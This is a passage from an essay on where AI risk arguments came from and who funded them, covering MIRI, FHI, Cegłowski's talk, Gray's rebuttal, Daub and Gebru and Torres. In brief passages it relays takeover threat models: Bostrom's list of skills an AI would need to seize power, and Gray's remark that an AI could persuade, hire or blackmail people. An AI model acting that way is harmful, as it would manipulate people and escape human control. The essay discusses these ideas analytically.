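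"None found" doesn't rule out Bay Area funding. MIRI lists only donors who gave at least $5,000 and wanted recognition. The Atkinses, who paid for MIRI's first years, are not on the list, and a Bay Area donor could be missing too. Sandberg doesn't name FHI's private donors. He mentions an Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety, which has the name of a technology investor, but gives no amount. Omohundro's company may have had local clients or investors. Oxford's gift records and the company's accounts would settle most of these questions.

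The gaps create uncertainty mainly about the works from 2008 onwards, and matter less for the older ones. Good finished his paper in 1964, so a hidden Silicon Valley patron who paid for it would have had to be interested in superhuman machines about forty years before Thiel showed such an interest.

Thiel's money could also have supported *Superintelligence* indirectly. Bostrom drew on ideas that Yudkowsky had developed, and SIAI was paying Yudkowsky while Bostrom was writing. Thiel may have helped pay for some of the work Bostrom read, even if Martin's school paid for most of Bostrom's writing time.

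### What money can do for an argument

A critic can accept all of these dates and still make a serious case that Silicon Valley shaped the debate over AI risk. Even if the arguments originated elsewhere, backers there could have influenced which ones became well known and which were forgotten by choosing which would have full-time advocates. Those choices could also have shaped what people think AI risk arguments are like.

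SIAI's finances support this. SIAI told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, or 36 to 50 per cent of the total. It was spending about $500,000 a year, including $80,000 on Yudkowsky's salary. Without Thiel's money, it would have raised at most $450,000 and would have had to find another donor, cut its spending or use its savings.

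Universities were unlikely to fund this work. Yudkowsky had no academic post, and the computer scientists whom McCullagh interviewed in 2001 saw no value in his ideas. Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. Its staff sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to bring in money, and Amlin's funding came with a research project on insurance models. Funders therefore influenced what FHI studied, and an institute whose money came with fewer conditions could spend more time on AI.

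Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the issue of *First Monday* that includes Gebru and Torres's article, complain more broadly that computer science publishing seems constrained by "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists". The introduction to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a Tech Policy Press podcast about the issue, quotes them. Their complaint fits the years after 2015 better than the years before. In the 2000s, rich donors instead used that power to sustain an argument that most computer scientists ignored.

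All of this concerns how the arguments spread. If it is right, Silicon Valley explains why so many people have heard of the intelligence explosion, but not how Good came to think of it. After 2005, the spread of the ideas is harder to separate from their origin, because donors who keep a writer employed also have some influence on what he writes next. That applies to *Value Is Fragile* and perhaps to Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter.

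The arguments also influenced donors. Musk praised *Superintelligence* before he gave FLI anything, which suggests that its argument attracted his money. Martin's gift is evidence that the arguments could attract a donor outside California, though he too had made his fortune in computing. The record better supports the claim that technology money kept AI risk research going than the narrower claim that Silicon Valley money did.

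### The culture of AI safety

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, asked how people who want to make advanced AI safe maintain a community and produce knowledge together. They traced the origins of the ideas of effective altruism (the movement to do the most good with the money and time available), existential risk and AI safety. They then analysed the community's web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

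They concluded that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its recruiting and research reinforce each other. In their opening example, an American computer science student joins a campus society, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the web forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers that other members posted. The forums shape her career, and she can bring their ideas into the company.

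This lets the critics explain how funding wins support for the arguments, which they couldn't do with a list of donations alone. A donor who has paid for the society, the career adviser and the prize doesn't have to persuade the student of anything. Ahmed and colleagues point to 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to these causes through his FTX Future Fund. His company went bankrupt that year and the fund dissolved, but they found the community "still going strong".

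They set out to describe a culture, and we can't learn from a description how many people would believe in AI risk if the money had gone elsewhere. The description also doesn't fit any single region well. They place the community's members in the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and the student's path starts with a book from Oxford. Money from Bankman-Fried, whose company operated from the Bahamas, arrived eight years after that book.

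### American money at Oxford and the closure of FHI

FHI came to depend on an American technology fortune only after *Superintelligence* had made it famous. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, granted it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was more than three times all the British funding that Sandberg itemises for the years up to 2016. FHI grew from three salaried researchers besides Bostrom to about 40 staff. A critic would have had a good case for calling FHI an outpost of American technology money in 2019, but would have been wrong to do so in 2009.

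The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed despite its funding. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 grant. FHI's closing statement blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Some former staff gave a less flattering account to Ough, whose magazine also receives money from Open Philanthropy. One wrote that FHI had "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and another had criticised Bostrom's management in a resignation letter.

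In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email, found by Torres, that he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. The university suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says the university later told him that it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

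## Cegłowski's 2016 talk on believers in Silicon Valley

Cegłowski gave his talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, ten months after Altman and Musk announced OpenAI. He spoke at length about the people who believe Bostrom's argument but said very little about where it came from. In the text on Idle Words, he never mentions Good or Vinge. He calls Bostrom a philosopher without saying that he works at Oxford, and dates *Superintelligence* to "last year", though it came out in 2014. The closest he comes to a history is a remark that a computer taking over the world is a stock idea in science fiction.

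### His remarks about place

| What Cegłowski says | Subject of the remark | Meaning of place |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Musk and many Silicon Valley investors find the argument persuasive | Who accepts it | Audience |
| Believers in Silicon Valley seem to work from Bostrom's list of skills that an AI would need | How believers behave | Audience |
| An American plutocrat, probably Musk, has hired programmers to break out of the simulation he thinks we live in | How one rich believer behaves | Audience |
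| Self-improvement is the "most unabashedly American premise" | The tone of a premise | A style |
| Yudkowsky's proposal contains "good old American values" | The tone of a proposal | A style |
| British and American science fiction lacks the humility of Stanisław Lem and the Strugatsky brothers | What people in the West read | A style |
| Many people in Silicon Valley work on crazy projects "under the cover of money" | What wealth pays for | Funder, but of the projects |
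| Mostly white, mostly male students at MIT are building AI (quoting Joi Ito) | Who builds AI | Location, but of the builders |
| His rich industry does nothing for poor people in California | The industry's conduct | None of the five |

Cegłowski's main claim about place is that the argument's audience is in Silicon Valley. Judging by the donations from Thiel and Musk, this was mostly right in 2016. He never says where anyone developed the argument, who employed them or who published it.

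Near the end of the talk, Cegłowski says the fix is better science fiction. He thinks Lem and the Strugatskys understood the limits of utopian thinking because they had lived through war and totalitarian rule. He is contrasting the Eastern bloc with the whole English-speaking world, which includes Oxford as well as Palo Alto. He allows one Western exception, the film director Stanley Kubrick. According to History of Information, Kubrick consulted Good about computing and AI while filming *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

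### The "American premise"

Cegłowski's sixth premise is that an AI will want to improve itself whatever its goals, and he called this premise American. He illustrated it with Tony Robbins, an American motivational speaker, and said that the machine would want "to be a better AI" and possibly live in a cooler enclosure. Calling the premise American is most likely a joke about self-help culture, but as a claim about who first thought of it, the label is about half right.

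Good's version does not need an ambitious machine. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined that people would educate a machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He treated the machine's motives as a possible obstacle, because a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself" with something better. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing. He also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, and suggested that an American and a Russian machine might meet at a summit and join together. In his famous 1965 passage, too, he wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine "could" design better ones.

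MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a point-by-point reply by Matthew Gray, quotes the 1959 novel *The Investigation* by Lem, the Polish writer whom Cegłowski recommends as a remedy. A character in the novel predicts an arms race between two electronic brains, one on each side of the ocean. Each side has to build a bigger brain than the other and grant whatever its brain asks for, and the first thing a brain will demand is its own expansion. Gray acknowledges that Lem may not have agreed with his character, but Lem had put the idea in print three years before Good's essay.

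The joke fits instrumental convergence better, since Omohundro and Yudkowsky are both American. Cegłowski also overstates the premise. As Gray points out, Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would be useful for many goals, not that every intelligent machine will want to improve itself.

Cegłowski's phrase "good old American values" refers to Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which proposes that an AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up together for longer. Cegłowski quotes the proposal to mock its vagueness, then tells his audience to go and write the code.

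### The evidence in the talk

Cegłowski quotes Bostrom directly, which is good evidence of what Bostrom thinks is at stake. In one passage, Bostrom describes tiny factories all over the globe producing nerve gas. In another, he represents the happiness of each future life as a single teardrop of joy and writes that these tears would refill the oceans every second for an immensely long time.

Cegłowski also takes from Bostrom's book a list of six things an AI would have to master to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He thinks believers in Silicon Valley have started to imitate the machine they fear, and calls this "AI cosplay". His favourite example is Altman, who he says had assigned teams to reinvent cities and was doing secret political work to influence the American election. One example,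 chosen because it fits, can't show how common this imitation is. It also doesn't show that a belief about AI caused Altman's behaviour, because an ambitious start-up investor might want to reinvent cities anyway.

Ito, who ran the MIT Media Lab, had told President Obama that many of the young men building AI felt that a general AI would spare them "messy stuff like politics and society". He was describing a hope about AI rather than a fear of it, and he was worried about his own students in Massachusetts. His remark supports Cegłowski's complaint that programmers want to turn the world into a programming problem, but it doesn't support a claim about who worries about extinction or where they live.

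The rest of his evidence is personal experience. Cegłowski works in the industry and has seen people in the rationalist community call those they consider ineffective "Non Player Characters", after the background figures in video games. As a programmer in California, he is in a good position to notice what his colleagues believe, but not to compare them with people in London or Boston. He could have made a better case for his claim about audience from public facts, but he introduces Altman as the head of Y Combinator and doesn't mention OpenAI or Musk's donation to safety research.

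### The inside argument

Cegłowski's "inside" objections, of which Gray counts eleven, address Bostrom's argument on its merits. They are easier to assess when grouped by the step of that argument they dispute than in the order of the talk.

Some of Cegłowski's arguments are about motives. He thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motivations, so a paper-clip machine might spend its time writing poems about paper clips. He also gives the example of his brilliant roommate, who did nothing but lie around and play *World of Warcraft*. Gray answers that a complex mind need not have complex goals, since a corporation can organise itself in complicated ways just to maximise its net present value. He partly accepts the point about the roommate, because people are not maximisers and so it may be possible to build machines with limited ambitions. But he expects that to take deliberate work,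 because it is easier to specify a quantity to maximise than to specify laziness.

Cegłowski also questions whether a machine could repeatedly redesign itself. A surgeon can't find the part of her brain that is good at surgery, operate on it and repeat, and he suspects that artificial minds would be just as interconnected. He adds that the AI of 2016 improved through more data, not through changes to itself. Gray replies that, unlike a surgeon, a program that discovers a faster way to do its calculations can install the change and restart.

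That reply shows that repeated improvement is possible but not that it would accelerate. A blog post from Princeton's CITP describes how it might not. If designing machines is like playing chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns, the rate of improvement might be proportional only to the logarithm of the machine's intelligence. After a time *T*, its intelligence would then be roughly *T* log *T*, which rises only slightly faster than a straight line. Going from 1,000 units of time to 2,000 would multiply intelligence by about 2.2. The post leaves open whether machine design is like this, but the possibility casts doubt on Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky also treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue in Good's thesis.

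In his objection about childhood, Cegłowski argues that an AI would have to learn at a human pace, as people need years among others before they can do much. Gray counters with the example of an old doctor who has seen twenty patients a day for twenty years, about 100,000 visits in all. He estimates that about that many people deal with Britain's National Health Service every 3.6 hours, so a system trained on a year of its data would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of experience. That figure is probably too high, because medical records leave out much of what a doctor learns in the room, but the difference in scale is real.

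Cegłowski uses cats and emus to question whether intelligence brings power. Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and in the 1930s emus scattered and so defeated Australian soldiers armed with machine guns. Gray replies that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to deal with the cat. It would also mostly deal with people, who are easier to persuade, employ or blackmail than cats. This seems right, but it doesn't answer Cegłowski's further objection that intelligence belongs to whole civilisations. He argues that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island.

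One of Cegłowski's eleven arguments, which he calls Slavic pessimism, works against his conclusion. He argues that people who can't build a secure webcam will not manage to give a self-improving machine the right values at the first attempt. That is a reason to doubt the proposed solution, but if the machine will be built anyway, it is also a reason to worry more.

### The outside argument

Cegłowski's other argument is for people who find Bostrom convincing. Set out in steps, it goes roughly like this:

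1. Clever arguments for strange conclusions can persuade people whether or not they are true. When Cegłowski lived in Vermont, late-night radio could convince him that a UFO was about to abduct him. The blogger Scott Alexander noticed that crackpot histories convinced him one after another, although they contradicted each other.
2. Failing to find the mistake in such an argument is therefore weak evidence for its conclusion.
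3. The form and setting of a belief can be a better guide, as with the visitors in robes who live in a remote compound.
4. Belief in superintelligence looks like a religion. It has a being with the powers of a god, several routes to immortality, a feeling of urgency and a need for money.
5. We should therefore hesitate to take it seriously, even if we can't refute it.

Alexander is a prominent writer in the rationalist community, whose members Cegłowski calls the craziest people in his industry. The first step of the argument therefore comes from a member of the group it is meant to discredit.

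Read charitably, the argument is about how sceptical to be at the start. Suppose that one in a thousand prophecies of this type comes true, and that someone then finds evidence a hundred times more likely if this prophecy is true than if it is false. The probability rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent, which is still low but no longer negligible. The outside view gives the starting probability, but only examining the case on its merits can show how strong the evidence is.

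Gray accepts that an idea's cranky appearance is evidence against it, but he thinks that once he has heard the arguments, he no longer needs to give much weight to how the speaker looked. Someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many earlier people had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost. The agronomist Norman Borlaug would have sounded absurd if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives. More generally, Gray objects that outside arguments work equally well against strange claims whether they are true or false.

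Gray and Cegłowski disagree mainly about how far people can trust themselves to judge an argument. Gray's reply depends on a careful listener being able to tell a good argument from a bad one, which Cegłowski denies in his second step. But Cegłowski is a very persuasive speaker, so a listener who fully accepted that step would have to distrust his talk as well.

Gray also thinks the belief looks better from the outside than Cegłowski suggests, and lists ten researchers in support. Only two had Bay Area affiliations, Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI. The others were at universities, institutes and companies elsewhere, including Google DeepMind, Imperial College London and the University of Toronto. Gray chose the names to make a point, so they don't show what most researchers thought. But an outside view based only on Silicon Valley investors would have left out some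 of the people associated with the belief.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The genetic fallacy is to assume that a belief's origin settles whether it is true. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, notes that two philosophers coined the term in 1934. A few years later Hans Reichenbach, who had lost his post in Berlin and fled to Istanbul, insisted that how someone arrived at a theory and whether the theory is justified are separate questions. He seems to have wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his own, for their "Jewish origin".

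The origin of a belief can still matter. If a man who sells umbrellas tells every customer that it is going to rain, his forecast is no evidence for or against rain. He would have said the same on a cloudless morning, so if the chance of rain was 30 per cent before he spoke, it is still 30 per cent afterwards. Srinivasan calls this sort of defect "alethic indifference", meaning that we have no independent reason to think that whatever produced the belief tends to produce true beliefs.

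Her oldest example is the Greek poet Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. Cegłowski makes a similar point when he compares believers in AI risk to nine-year-olds camping in the back yard, who shine torches on the tent wall and mistake their own shadows for a monster. If ambitious people would imagine a power-hungry machine no matter what AI is really like, the fact that they imagine one is not evidence about AI.

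Cegłowski suggests that the arguments may appeal to religious instincts and that enthusiasts may give more credit to more outlandish ideas. Gray disputes the second point, saying that crazier ideas may win headlines but don't seem to attract more researchers or money. Neither offers data, though someone could compare the ideas in the field that gained funding with those that did not.

If Cegłowski is right about both, the enthusiasts' agreement would be worth little as evidence. That matters because he discusses the scenario only because so many people take it seriously. But the arguments wouldn't necessarily be bad. A process at work among Silicon Valley investors in 2016 can't explain why Good believed in an intelligence explosion in 1962. Religious instinct might, since it isn't confined to one region and Good did joke that his machines would give us an effective "deus ex machina", but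 that explanation would no longer be specific to Silicon Valley.

Srinivasan points out that to show that a process is unreliable, a critic first has to say what the process was, and the two sides will describe it differently. For example, a critic might say that a programmer in Berkeley fears AI because her friends do, and would have thought otherwise in Cleveland. She might reply that her friends only lent her Bostrom's book, and that she checked each step of the argument herself. Which description is fairer depends partly on whether the steps hold up, so the critic still has to assess the argument, which tracing the belief's history was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone could also use the same method against Cegłowski, by attributing his scepticism to his memories of communism, when people were told that they had to fix the world before their own lives could improve.

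Cegłowski's inside objections avoid this problem. If returns to machine design diminish quickly enough, there will be no intelligence explosion, regardless of who believes in one. Such objections also show which claim to investigate, and they can turn out to be wrong. For example, his remark about how AI systems improve described the systems of 2016, and later systems could prove it wrong. Gray ends with five propositions, none of them about who believes in AI risk, and says that giving up any of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. They include the claims that a machine can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent, and that self-improvement could double its abilities in something closer to weeks than years.

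Much of the outside argument, however, concerns the effects of believing in AI risk, not whether the risk is real. Cegłowski introduces it by asking what kind of person "sincerely believing this stuff" turns someone into. Srinivasan argues that many critics who write histories of ideas, including Nietzsche and Foucault, want to know what a belief does and whose power it supports. Read this way, Cegłowski is warning that fear of a future machine flatters powerful people and distracts them from the surveillance they are already building. He could be right even if the fear is justified. Gray, by contrast, thinks attention to one danger of AI will probably draw attention to the others. Deciding between Cegłowski and Gray would require evidence about what worried executives and regulators did.

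### Chiang's essay and the retellings

The science fiction writer Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, went further than Cegłowski. He started from Musk's story of an AI assigned to pick strawberries and argued that the machine resembles unchecked capitalism. He wrote that Silicon Valley capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", a line quoted in Salon's *Ted Chiang examines how Silicon Valley has become its own worst nightmare* (2017). This is Xenophanes' argument again, but "created" makes it a claim about who formulated the fear, which Cegłowski never makes. The dates and places of Bostrom's paper-clip machine and Wiener's bottle factory count against that claim. The likeness to business is still real, and Gray had compared a single-minded AI to a corporation eleven months earlier. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely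 Smart Computers* (2018), a reply on Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, accepted the likeness and extended it to evolution, which optimises for reproduction, and politics, which optimises for getting elected. If so many processes share the pattern, the resemblance to capitalism is poor evidence that capitalists invented the fear.

People who summarised Cegłowski's talk also put more emphasis on history and geography than he had. In December, Boing Boing (2016) told readers that he had spent 45 minutes "delving into the origin of the idea" and explaining why so many brilliant people believe it, but he had only explained why they believe it. The June 2026 summary on Boing Boing mentions the scenario's admirers in Silicon Valley and no other place. It mentions Hawking, the Cambridge physicist whom Cegłowski had named first among the believers, only as an example of someone who can't get a cat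 into a carrier.

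## Daub's 2020 book on ideas that Silicon Valley took from elsewhere

Adrian Daub wrote much more than Cegłowski about where Silicon Valley's ideas came from, but he does not seem to have traced AI risk arguments. Reviews and publishers' descriptions of *What Tech Calls Thinking* (2020) mention disruption, genius, communication, failure and dropping out of college, but not machines that escape human control.

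Daub teaches German and comparative literature at Stanford University, so he criticizes Silicon Valley from inside it. He became curious in about 2012, when some of his best students took technology jobs believing they would do good there. By the time he started writing, many of them had come back disillusioned and were suggesting people for him to look into. In the extract Macmillan prints, he says the Valley "likes to pretend its ideas don't have any history".

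### What Daub has said about AI risk

Daub commented on AI risk in two interviews in 2026, both about his sequel, *What Tech Calls Governing*. In *The Sunday Interview* (2026), an episode of the podcast Straight White American Jesus, he warned critics of the industry not to fall into "AI doomerism". He thinks predictions of doom and promises that AI will solve everything both mistakenly treat AI as a force of nature and leave out politics. He expects companies and regulators to make decisions about AI, just as somebody has to decide where a railway line goes and governments can license printing presses.

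This doesn't answer the AI risk argument, which is that a capable enough machine could stop people from making those decisions. Daub thinks we would all be finished if an AI got hold of nuclear codes, but he set that case aside and otherwise relied on AI having serious limitations. A few months later, in Gazetteer SF's *Adrian Daub knows what tech wants from politics*, he said that as a literature professor he would not say what AI can and can't do. Without a view on that, he can criticize how people talk about doom but can't say how likely it is. Also, not everyone who developed these arguments ignored politics, since Good wanted the United Nations to control his machine.

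Daub also told Gazetteer SF that the valuations of the big AI companies seem to depend on "downright apocalyptic claims" about what AI will one day be able to do. His point is about what attracts investors now, and it covers promises as well as warnings. He did not mention effective altruism or longtermism in either interview, or say where AI risk arguments began.

### Disruption, from Schumpeter to Uber

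Daub's clearest example is "disruption," which he traces to Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist who was teaching at Harvard when he wrote about "creative destruction" in 1942. Schumpeter meant that new products and methods keep ruining old businesses, as the railways ruined the stagecoach companies. He saw this as the essential fact about capitalism, but he expected capitalism's success to wear away the institutions that protected it, and socialism to follow.

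In the 1990s Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave managers a narrower theory, which did not address whether capitalism would last. In his account, a successful company keeps improving its product for its best customers, while a newcomer sells something cheaper and worse to people the company ignores. The newcomer's product improves until it is good enough for nearly everyone, and the older company reacts too late. Griffith Review's *Networked hatred* gives the examples of phone cameras, which took worse pictures than SLR cameras, and MP3s, which sounded worse than CDs.

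The technology industry then used the word "disruption" for almost any new company that challenged an established one. In *Disupting 'disruption'*, Naughton wrote, "Everybody and his dog wants to be in the disruption business." He thought the idea flattered start-up founders by casting them as clever outsiders bringing down men in suits. Uber became a standard example, but Christensen and two colleagues objected in 2015 that the company did not fit his theory because its first customers already took taxis.

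Daub himself objects that disruption mostly rearranges what already exists. In a passage from his *Guardian* essay that Belshaw quotes in *The discourse of disruption*, he wrote that Uber left the experience of taking a cab largely the same but got rid of steady jobs, unions and anyone else's chance of making money from the ride.

By this stage the word "disruption" had lost both Schumpeter's pessimism and Christensen's test for what counts as disruptive, which was convenient for founders. Quoting Schumpeter in full would have meant telling investors that capitalism was going to end, and a founder's company might have failed Christensen's test.

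Daub calls the book a literary analysis of the stories that people in technology tell about themselves. Most of his evidence is their language, which he reads closely. He also looks at their education, and argues that entrepreneurs who copied Steve Jobs and Bill Gates by dropping out of college have a limited understanding of the thinkers they cite. Finally, he draws on the history of the 1960s counterculture, which the German edition, *Was das Valley denken nennt*, presents as an influence on all of the industry's favourite ideas.

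The evidence about what founders have read is the hardest to judge. When an editor suggested an intellectual history of Silicon Valley, Daub refused because he thought the label would dignify people who had read a third of a book on an exercise bike. A slogan shows how someone uses an idea, but it is weak evidence of how much he read of the book it came from. For example, a founder who understood Schumpeter might still leave out the part about socialism when talking to investors.

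### How far away "elsewhere" is

Some of the thinkers Daub discusses were much closer to Silicon Valley than Schumpeter was. One is René Girard, a French literary scholar who argued that people want things because other people want them. Girard published the theory in Paris in 1961, while he was teaching in Baltimore, and moved to Stanford twenty years later. Peter Thiel, the investor who did most to popularize the theory in Silicon Valley, studied at Stanford in the 1980s. He often names Girard as its source.

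The Esalen Institute, a New Age retreat that Daub also counts as a source, is in Big Sur, a few hours' drive down the coast. The counterculture was partly local as well. Daub told Straight White American Jesus that its Northern Californian version was compatible with founding companies, usually small ones, a point he credited to his Stanford colleague Fred Turner. His method therefore shows that the industry's ideas are older than the industry, but not that they came from another place.

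In the same interview he gave the name of Thiel's data company, Palantir, as a newer example. In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, a palantír is a stone for seeing distant things, and using one ruins the wizard Saruman. The company took the name and the idea of seeing far, but not the warning about using the stone. Tolkien was a professor at Oxford, so his novel is another Oxford book with admirers in Silicon Valley.

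Daub defines "Silicon Valley" more narrowly than most critics. He says he is describing a small group of famous billionaires, not the average employee of Google or Meta. To check whether the whole region had moved to the right with them, he looked at votes in the three counties where most of its 900,000 or more technology workers live. By his unfinished count, Donald Trump gained only thousands of votes there between 2020 and 2024, and more Democrats stopped voting. Similarly, Thiel's and Musk's donations are good evidence of their own views on AI risk, but they don't show how many engineers in Palo Alto were worried about superintelligence.

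### AI risk arguments as a test of the pattern

In each of Daub's cases, an idea starts outside the industry, and people in the industry simplify it and forget or ignore where it came from. He has not applied this pattern to AI risk arguments and might not agree with the results of doing so.

The intelligence explosion fits the first part, since Good wrote about it in the early 1960s without any connection to Silicon Valley. It could also fit the second part. Good called the ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. An executive who repeated the promise without the condition would be treating Good as the industry treated Schumpeter. Someone would have to collect examples to find out how common this is.

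The third part fits badly, because Vinge and Yudkowsky both credited Good.

*Superintelligence* fits Daub's pattern better. Musk recommended the book to his followers, then compared building AI to summoning a demon. His version is simpler and easier to remember, but it replaces Bostrom's paper-clip machine with something that wants to do harm. That loses the idea that a machine could be dangerous without malice, on which much of the argument depends. Musk did not hide his source, though, since he had told his followers to read the book.

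The wider vocabulary also partly fits Daub's account. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) credits Bostrom with coining "existential risk" in 2002, traces longtermism to his work, and says his Oxford institute received large sums from Tallinn and Musk. On this account, the ideas came before the technology money, as in Daub's cases. But Asher Kessler, of the London School of Economics, writes in the *International Journal of Communication* that he thinks longtermism formed in the first two decades of this century, when parts of Bostrom's philosophy and FHI's research were combined with effective altruism and Silicon Valley discourse. If he is right, Silicon Valley helped to create longtermism as well as importing it.

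Instrumental convergence doesn't fit Daub's pattern, in which the tech industry gets credit for other people's ideas. Omohundro made the argument in Palo Alto, and it came back to Silicon Valley through the book Bostrom wrote at Oxford. Bostrom is likely to get the credit, though he cited Omohundro, so a careful reader could find out where the argument came from.

Value fragility doesn't fit Daub's account either. Yudkowsky wrote the standard statement of it in the Bay Area, drawing on years of his own work, so he hadn't taken the idea from someone else and forgotten whose it was.

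Yudkowsky's early career shows how easily an origin story can be told in the wrong order. New Statesman (2025) correctly places the founding of SIAI in Atlanta, but says he started LessWrong before writing *Coding a Transhuman AI*, the paper that brought him collaborators. He wrote the paper by 2000 and started LessWrong in 2009. A reader who trusted the magazine's order would think a community centred in the Bay Area came before the institute in Georgia.

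### Whether a borrowed origin explains an idea's influence

Many reviewers liked the book. In a *New York Times* review quoted by Daub's publisher, Virginia Heffernan wrote that in his hands Silicon Valley's founding concepts "don't make money; they fall apart". Current Affairs' *The Shallowness of What Tech Calls Thinking* (2021) valued the book for showing how technology companies justify their decisions, and thought this could help their workers organize. According to *Rethinking Our Tech Mythology*, Daub said five years after the book came out that he "wouldn't really change a word".

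The most serious criticism came from Dispatches' *Book Review—What Tech Calls Thinking, by Adrian Daub*. Daub points out that the industry respects people who build platforms more than people who make the content on them. The reviewer agrees, but questions whether this is because programmers haven't read enough of the German philosopher Adorno. The reviewer thinks it is enough to explain the attitude by how platforms make money, which is by keeping users in front of advertisements. The reviewer also thinks Daub sometimes misses the truth, even if trivial, in the slogans he mocks.

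The criticism about profit seems right as far as influence goes. The history of disruption explains why the word was available to founders and what it used to mean, but not why it caught on, since most old ideas never become popular. Griffith Review offers an explanation: Christensen published his theory just as venture capitalists were looking for new ways to justify cutthroat business models. Schumpeter had written down his version half a century earlier, so that version alone can't explain why the idea became fashionable when it did.

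Another reviewer noticed that Daub never mentions Barbrook and Cameron, who wrote about the Californian ideology 25 years earlier and found some of the same influences, including Ayn Rand and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan. The reviewer doubted that this was an oversight and thought Barbrook and Cameron's insights had become common knowledge. That is a fair excuse, but it also applies to some founders who talk about disruption without mentioning Schumpeter. People normally lose track of an idea's source as the idea becomes popular, so Daub's case is stronger where the industry has also dropped something inconvenient.

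AI risk raises the same problem of timing. Good's paper had been in print for about forty years when Thiel first gave money to SIAI, so the argument's British and American origins can't explain why rich people in California began supporting it then. Profit is a less obvious explanation here than it is for platforms, because warning that a product might kill everyone is an odd way to sell it. Daub's remark about valuations suggests that such a warning could still help, because a frightening product also sounds powerful. That might apply to companies that sell AI, but it doesn't explain Thiel's gifts in 2005 and 2006, which went to a non-profit with nothing to sell.

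## Gebru and Torres, 2023 to 2026: British and American eugenics, Oxford and California

Gebru and Torres trace the wish to build AGI, more than AI risk arguments, to an origin much older than Silicon Valley. DAIR states their question as "How did AGI come to be a dominant goal in AI?" *First Monday* published their article in April 2024, but they had been presenting its thesis since 2023, in Torres's essays for Truthdig and at an online event. Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* transcribes the event.

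In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety because it has no agreed definition. By contrast, engineers can test a system built for one job, such as reading X-rays, against a standard for that job. Gebru and Torres then ask why so many people in AI still treat building AGI as an unquestioned goal, and answer with their thesis about Anglo-American eugenics.

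In this account, AI risk arguments arose together with the wish to build AGI. Torres wrote in the 2023 Truthdig essay that warnings of human extinction had "emerged alongside" the race to build AGI. At the event, Torres said that AI's boosters and doomers share a worldview. Both hope for digital minds, immortality and the settlement of space, and they differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody.

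This claim describes what believers want but doesn't explain why some of them came to expect a disaster. The closest thing to an explanation in the transcript is Torres's remark that Yudkowsky's views shifted in the early 2000s, when he "got a bit more anxious about the singularity". Torres doesn't connect that shift with eugenics. A history of AI risk arguments would have to explain it above all, because Yudkowsky had set out to build the machine himself.

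### From Galton to the AI companies

The lineage has about seven steps, most of them outside the Bay Area.

| Step | Date | Place | Contribution, according to Gebru and Torres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis Galton and eugenics | 1883 (the word) | London | The aim of improving the human stock |
| Julian Huxley and transhumanism | 1957 | London | The aim of going beyond the human species |
| Max More and the Extropians | From 1988 | Southern California | The first organised transhumanist movement |
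| Yudkowsky and singularitarianism | From 2000 | Atlanta, then the Bay Area | The focus on an intelligence explosion |
| Ben Goertzel's book on AGI | 2007 | Rockville, Maryland | A name for the goal |
| Bostrom, FHI and effective altruism | From 2005 | Oxford | A moral case for putting the far future first |
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | 2010, 2015 and 2021 | London and San Francisco | The attempt to build it |

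Galton, an English scientist and cousin of Charles Darwin, wanted people with qualities he admired to have more children, so that those qualities would become more common over many generations. Torres calls this the first wave of eugenics. American eugenicists took up the idea, and many states passed laws to sterilize people they considered unfit.

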